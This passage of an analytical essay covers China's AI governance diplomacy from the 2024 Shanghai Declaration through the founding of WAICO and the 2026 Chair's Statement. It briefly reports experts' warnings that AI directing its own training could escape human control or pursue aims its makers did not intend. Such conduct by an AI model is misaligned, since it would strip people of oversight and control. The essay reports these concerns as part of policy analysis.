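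None of the pieces in the table mentions the clauses on terrorists or hacking. They do report concerns about safety, mostly from Chinese scientists and executives. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, complained in China Daily that only 1 per cent of investment went into AI security. In Wu's television report, Zhang Ya-Qin, by then a dean at Tsinghua University, said countries needed to agree on red lines, and Gaël Varoquaux, a French researcher, welcomed a joint statement on AI that China and France had issued in May. Varoquaux worried that separate Chinese and French language models would open gaps between the two societies.

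The campaign also promoted Shanghai itself. In *City takes key role in nurturing AI*, written for China Daily's international weekly, Wang and Shi (2024) presented the declaration and Müller's new centre as signs of the city's effort to become a "highland of AI". Another article, on the State Council's portal gov.cn, advertised Shanghai's nearly 350 AI companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan (2.8 million dollars).

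### Xinhua in Chinese and in English

Xinhua's Chinese commentary, which Huanqiu carried on 7 July, came out a day after the English feature. It was harsher about the United States, though it did not name the country. The reporters attacked "small yard, high fence" and sanctions in their own voice, then listed Li's remedies, including free trade in equipment.

The English feature does not mention the "small yard" or sanctions. Its criticism comes from Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, who opposed attempts to monopolise AI resources, dictate rules alone or form exclusive alliances. It also quotes George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who found it "understandable" that Washington wanted an advantage over Beijing, but warned of the consequences if countries could not agree to keep AI from becoming a weapon. Nothing in the Chinese commentary is as sympathetic to the American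 position.

The risks mentioned also differ. Chinese readers got Xue Lan's warning about loss of control, while the English feature has a milder list from Zhou: data leaks, breaches of privacy and copyright, disinformation, bias and lost jobs.

Chinese coverage was not consistently tough at home and polite abroad. The People's Daily used "small yard, high fence" in English on 9 July. The scholar Yao Xu of Fudan University, writing in the paper's Chinese-language overseas edition in an article republished by Huanqiu, complained only that some countries stretched the idea of security and put up fences against cooperation. The two Xinhua pieces may differ because one is a commentary and the other a news feature.

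### How outsiders took it

Concordia AI's brief summary mentioned misuse by hackers and terrorists, which the state media pieces had left out. New Atlas, a technology news site, was much more enthusiastic in an article that gives China Daily as its source. The headline was "USA and China agree humanity must come first", but the only agreement the article reports is that the United States co-sponsored China's UN resolution. No American official endorsed the declaration. The site also wrongly called the declaration the first governance guidelines for AI, as UNESCO, the OECD and the G7 had already published principles or guidance. The article's long list of highlights conveys the declaration's general goodwill but little of its diplomacy, leaving out the UN's role, technology transfer and the call for developing countries to have more say.

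A short summary by the American law firm Akin was more useful to its clients because it kept the parts of Li's speech most likely to affect a company: free trade in equipment, cross-border data and supply chains.

Foreign specialists at Concordia AI's forum on 5 July were mainly interested in safety testing and relations between Washington and Beijing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubted that leaders could soon agree on AI safety. He preferred "safety in parallel", in which each country works on safety at home while experts compare methods. Xue Lan wanted China to be included in global discussions and promised that Chinese-led ones would include others. Concordia AI's summary of the opening remarks by Zhuang, the Shanghai official, does not mention the declaration, which the city had released the day before.

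### An offer or a bid for influence

Roberts (2024), a researcher at Oxford and at the British defence think tank RUSI, was sceptical of the declaration. In *China's ambitions for global AI governance*, Roberts thought it carried "little significance" in isolation and mattered only as part of a wider Chinese campaign, which Roberts saw as a reaction to weakness, though many commentators saw it as a sign of strength. In Roberts's account, Western states had written most of the existing AI principles, at times with the intention of excluding China. ChatGPT then made Beijing worry about political stability just as world leaders were taking up AI governance, and China risked being left out again.

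Roberts mainly complained that China preached inclusion while mostly building partnerships against Western dominance, through groups of developing and emerging countries such as the G77 and BRICS. Roberts also cited as evidence China's absence from the Seoul statement, which "could be interpreted" as reluctance to join anything not led by China or the UN, though there are other plausible explanations. A coalition against Western dominance may still bring its members computers and training.

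Others tied the campaign directly to chips. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described Xi's 2023 initiative as partly an effort to push back against Washington, and called its passage on monopolies and coercive measures a "thinly veiled broadside". That charge fits the declaration less well, because its language is softer, but it fits Li's call for free trade in equipment, which would have helped China far more than countries that could not afford the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2026) saw a broader aim of winning the Global South's support for a vision of technology in which the state is central. Li's readout gives little direct support for this view, but the declaration's clause on respecting each country's economic and social system does.

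The favourable reading of the declaration focuses on countries that attended neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul summit. Cai, a professor at Fudan, argued in September that documents such as the declaration do not restrict cooperation to members and so reduce the risk of rival blocs. This is true, but China gives up little by it, because the declaration has no members. The East Asian Institute's *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), from Singapore, likewise describes the declaration as a way to promote inclusive cooperation, with the UN in an important role. Jose Roberto, Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai, gave the most practical response, telling Xinhua that the consulate was arranging visits to AI institutions in Shanghai and Beijing. A diplomat has reason to be polite to the host country's news agency, but the declaration's readers could at least use such visits.

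Though a promoter, Cai described China as about ten months behind America in basic advances in large language models, with partnerships abroad that were mostly about research and products, and without rule-making groups comparable to NATO or the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). Cai and Roberts largely agreed that China had a weak position in making international rules, but they disagreed about the UN. Cai considered it the best place to bring scattered national rules together because its membership was nearly universal. Roberts considered it legitimate but too gridlocked for many of the problems of a fast-moving technical field, and wanted China and the West to work together in several institutions at once.

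## September 2024 to December 2026: the documents and the organisation that followed

After the 2024 conference, Chinese diplomats resumed their work on AI at the United Nations and concentrated on capacity building, a phrase that does not appear in the declaration. On 25 September 2024, at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan. Under the plan, China would hold ten training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The declaration had included no numerical target or deadline. In December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends, the UN's term for an informal group of states that promote a common cause, to keep capacity building on the UN agenda.

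### July 2025: an action plan and a proposed organisation

The Shanghai conference issued its next general text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, on 26 July 2025. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (full text)* (2025) opens its 13 points with the idea that AI can be an "international public good" that benefits every country.

The drafters were far more specific about safety than those of 2024, whose declaration had gone little further than encouraging each country to test AI by level of risk. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, they wanted countries to build shared platforms for testing AI and to recognise each other's results, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market. They also proposed emergency plans, a global framework for sharing information about threats, more research on interpretability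 (the study of what happens inside a model), and safety guidelines for communities that publish open-source models.

Concordia AI thought the plan strongly supported international safety measures but doubted its practical effect. The organisers had issued it in the conference's name, not the central government's, and no ministry had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out, so a foreign official who wanted to start a shared testing platform that August would not have known whom to contact.

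Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the opening ceremony, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Official media then published a short announcement that placed WAICO's headquarters "tentatively" in Shanghai and listed three goals: cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. Li had made the same three proposals, in the same order, in his July 2024 speech. At a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other governments to help design the organisation but gave no timetable.

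Speakers in the main halls now raised some of the dangers that the declaration had left out. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the party's Politburo in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Yu Xiaohui, who ran a state research institute that helps write China's AI standards, spoke of misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. His institute also released an update to a set of voluntary safety commitments from December 2024, which 22 companies had now signed, up from 17. The companies promised to look harder at abuse in high-risk settings, but the new text did not define the risks, and Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of their practices generic. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance, only one more than in 2024.

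That same week, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a "Shanghai Consensus" at a separate dialogue, calling for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. It is a statement by individual experts, not governments.

### July 2026: Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement

Xi Jinping opened the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Caixin Global reports that he promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, and centres for AI applications set up with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). China would also provide 30 countries with its "Mazu" system, which uses AI to give early warning of dangerous weather. The training places come to a thousand a year, or seven or eight each year for each of the 130-odd countries in the G77. That could help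 a small ministry but would not be enough to create a national AI industry.

Xi also spoke about loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of Berlin's Mercator Institute for China Studies called this the first time Xi was known to have mentioned that risk about AI specifically. He had raised it in January at a closed Politburo session on future technologies in general.

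The organisers issued a 15-point statement the same day. Its official English title, given in Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), makes its status clearer than the declaration's was. In diplomacy, a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and the other participants do not have to agree to it. The statement rarely uses the "we" of the 2024 declaration. Xinhua's Chinese text attributes most of the opening views to "the conference", and the points mainly set out what "should" happen.

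The Hindi service of China Radio International (2026), a state broadcaster, headlined the statement as a 15-point "Shanghai Declaration". The summary on the same page correctly calls it a chair's statement, so the headline was probably shorthand. Anyone searching for the declaration in Hindi may still find the statement instead.

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 Chair's Statement |
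|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Data, hacking, disinformation, terrorism; testing by risk level | Shared testing, exchange of threat information, emergency plans, research | AI always under human control; guardrails on frontier models; limits on agents; protection of critical infrastructure |
| Development | Industry, research, infrastructure; fewer technical barriers | Innovation, infrastructure, sustainability; safety rules for open source | AI in every sector; energy supply; jobs; open source within the limits of intellectual property; trade rules |
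| Capacity building | Phrase absent, though parts of the substance are there | Linked with safety | A "prominent position" in global governance; the UN resolution cited |

The biggest change is in the safety row. The chair asked the world's leading AI companies to develop their systems prudently, fit large models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. This is close to the Bletchley participants' view that the makers of the most powerful systems have a special responsibility. It also suited China, because several of those companies were American. The chair tied the request to cybersecurity and named finance, electricity, communications and transport as sectors at risk.

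Another point covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as sending messages or making purchases. Under this point, developers should define which decisions an agent may take, keep a record of what it does and warn users of risks. At about the same time, China's internet regulator issued a separate initiative on agents, with a section on respecting different countries' models of governance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended, reported in DigiChina that speakers at the smaller forums were still debating whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

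As in 2024, biological weapons, military use and human rights are absent, although the chair did mention the rights and dignity of workers. The pledges on public consultation and social surveys no longer appear.

### Where the later ideas came from

The 2024 declaration came before all of this and covers many of the same subjects, but the documents give little support for treating it as the source. In 2026 the chair cited the UN resolution on capacity building by its title and welcomed the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI, but did not mention the conference's own declaration of two years earlier. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault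 and colleagues (2026), also treats that initiative as the precursor. It compares WAICO with fourteen other international AI texts and bodies, not including the declaration.

Most of the wording shared by the 2024 and 2026 texts is older than the declaration, so it is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The call for equal rights, opportunities and rules among countries was already in the 2023 initiative, as was the list of terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. The demand for permanent human control is missing from the 2024 declaration, so it must also have come from somewhere else.

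The closest precedent for WAICO from July 2024 is Li's speech, which called for an international mechanism open to all. Work at the UN may also have contributed. According to Caixin Global, the plan for WAICO accelerated after China and Zambia had promoted capacity building in New York. Xi raised the plan at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, and by the following June the government was "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

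The declaration may still have helped without being cited. It was the first text from the conference under its new governance title, and the organisers issued another general text in each of the next two years. Officials who drafted those texts would certainly have known it. But China already had the initiative, the UN resolution and Li's speech to build on, and it is hard to identify anything in WAICO that would be missing if Chen Jining had never released the declaration.

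### What WAICO has

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. Until then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters. WAICO is not part of the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

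Unlike the declaration, WAICO has identifiable members, a founding agreement and an address. It also has a structure, at least on paper. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-members as observers.

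Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They brought the total to 37, and there is no sign of further signatures by early December. SESEC counts 16 signatories in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. It also repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for about two-fifths of those people.

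No European Union member has joined WAICO, and neither has the United States or India. Thailand has not joined either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya belong to WAICO. Far more governments had sponsored China's UN resolution, but sponsorship required almost nothing of them, while joining an organisation may bring fees, meetings and awkward questions from the US government.

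Xinhua reported on 19 July that WAICO's priority will be capacity building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in governance. China would be by far the largest supplier among the members, so the matching service could bring its companies a good deal of business, though the buyers could still benefit.

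### What is unsettled

Xinhua reported in Chinese on 19 July that the signing laid a foundation for WAICO's formal establishment, and that China would work with the founding members to get it running as soon as possible. Xinhua's English headline that month was worded less carefully and described mankind as "creating" the organisation. Agreements of this kind usually take effect only after a certain number of governments have ratified them, but the official accounts of the ceremony give no such number and no starting date.

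Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored institutions out of five. A body earned a point if its charter was public, and another if it was clear who its members were. The other three points were for having a budget, a secretariat and rules for voting. In June 2026 WAICO scored one, the same as the 2023 initiative, while the EU's AI Act scored five. The signed agreement covers structure, decision-making and membership, so WAICO's score would now be higher, perhaps four if the charter counts as public. It would still miss the point for a budget, because nobody has announced who will pay. In August SESEC found that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Much is still undecided, but Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has shown interest by offering to host a regional office.

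Guey and colleagues also scored each body's priorities. They added up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, each worth up to one point, and subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO got +2, the Bletchley summit −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. They concluded that no existing organisation combined a development agenda, membership open to any state and no test of political values. The finding is useful, but they scored WAICO from China's early promises and most of the others from texts that governments had negotiated. The formula also combines rights and safety, so it cannot clearly show that China moved a long way on safety but hardly at all on human rights in the 2026 statement.

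### A service to poorer countries or a Chinese sphere

Specialists disagreed about how much the new safety language meant. Writing in DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu argued that while Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem and regulate their uses. Now that Chinese models were near the frontier, Lu argued, a country that wanted to lead had to engage with other countries' worries. Lu left open whether action would follow. Arcesati was more doubtful that Chinese leaders shared the international safety community's concern about AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The meaning of "control" also still varied, and an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech used the word for preserving human judgement and power more broadly.

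Visitors to the conference brought back mixed evidence. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators still concentrated on information security and political content, and that loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities. Several people in the industry told him that American chip controls made matters worse, because developers short of computing power use less of it for testing. Companies that want the chips have an interest in making this argument, though it may be true.

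Suspicion of WAICO is mostly about dependence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that it was a bid to compete with the United States and to move the Global South onto Chinese chips, models and software. Schaefer thought the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, but wanted to see a wider range of countries sign up. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought the promise of inclusion would appeal to countries without leading AI companies, which make up most of the world. Costigan doubted that Beijing would put diversity before its own political preferences, and gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data, in traditional characters and minority languages, and seems unlikely to get Beijing's help.

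China replies that countries do not have to choose. According to Xinhua, joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others and will not put unnecessary limits on its AI development. The organisation is open to every state. Such light obligations should reassure a government that buys from both American and Chinese companies, but they also mean that WAICO will probably not be able to make anyone test a model or add guardrails, whatever the 2026 statement calls for. Chinese officials can also point to demand for capacity building. Graylin and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 submissions the UN collected for its first global dialogue on AI, in Geneva that July, governments put capacity building first, while most non-governmental groups put safety first.

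Graylin judged that the critics were right about China's intentions and that its defenders were right about the content of the programme. The programme closely matches a fund for skills, data and computing power that Guterres wants the UN to create. Graylin wants Western governments to seek observer status at WAICO and link the programme to the fund. They could then see how the money and standards were handled, but their presence would also give WAICO some credibility.

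The offer also depends on China keeping its technology open. Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing would go on supporting open-source models for now, but expected stricter testing before release. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, had just asked the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries.
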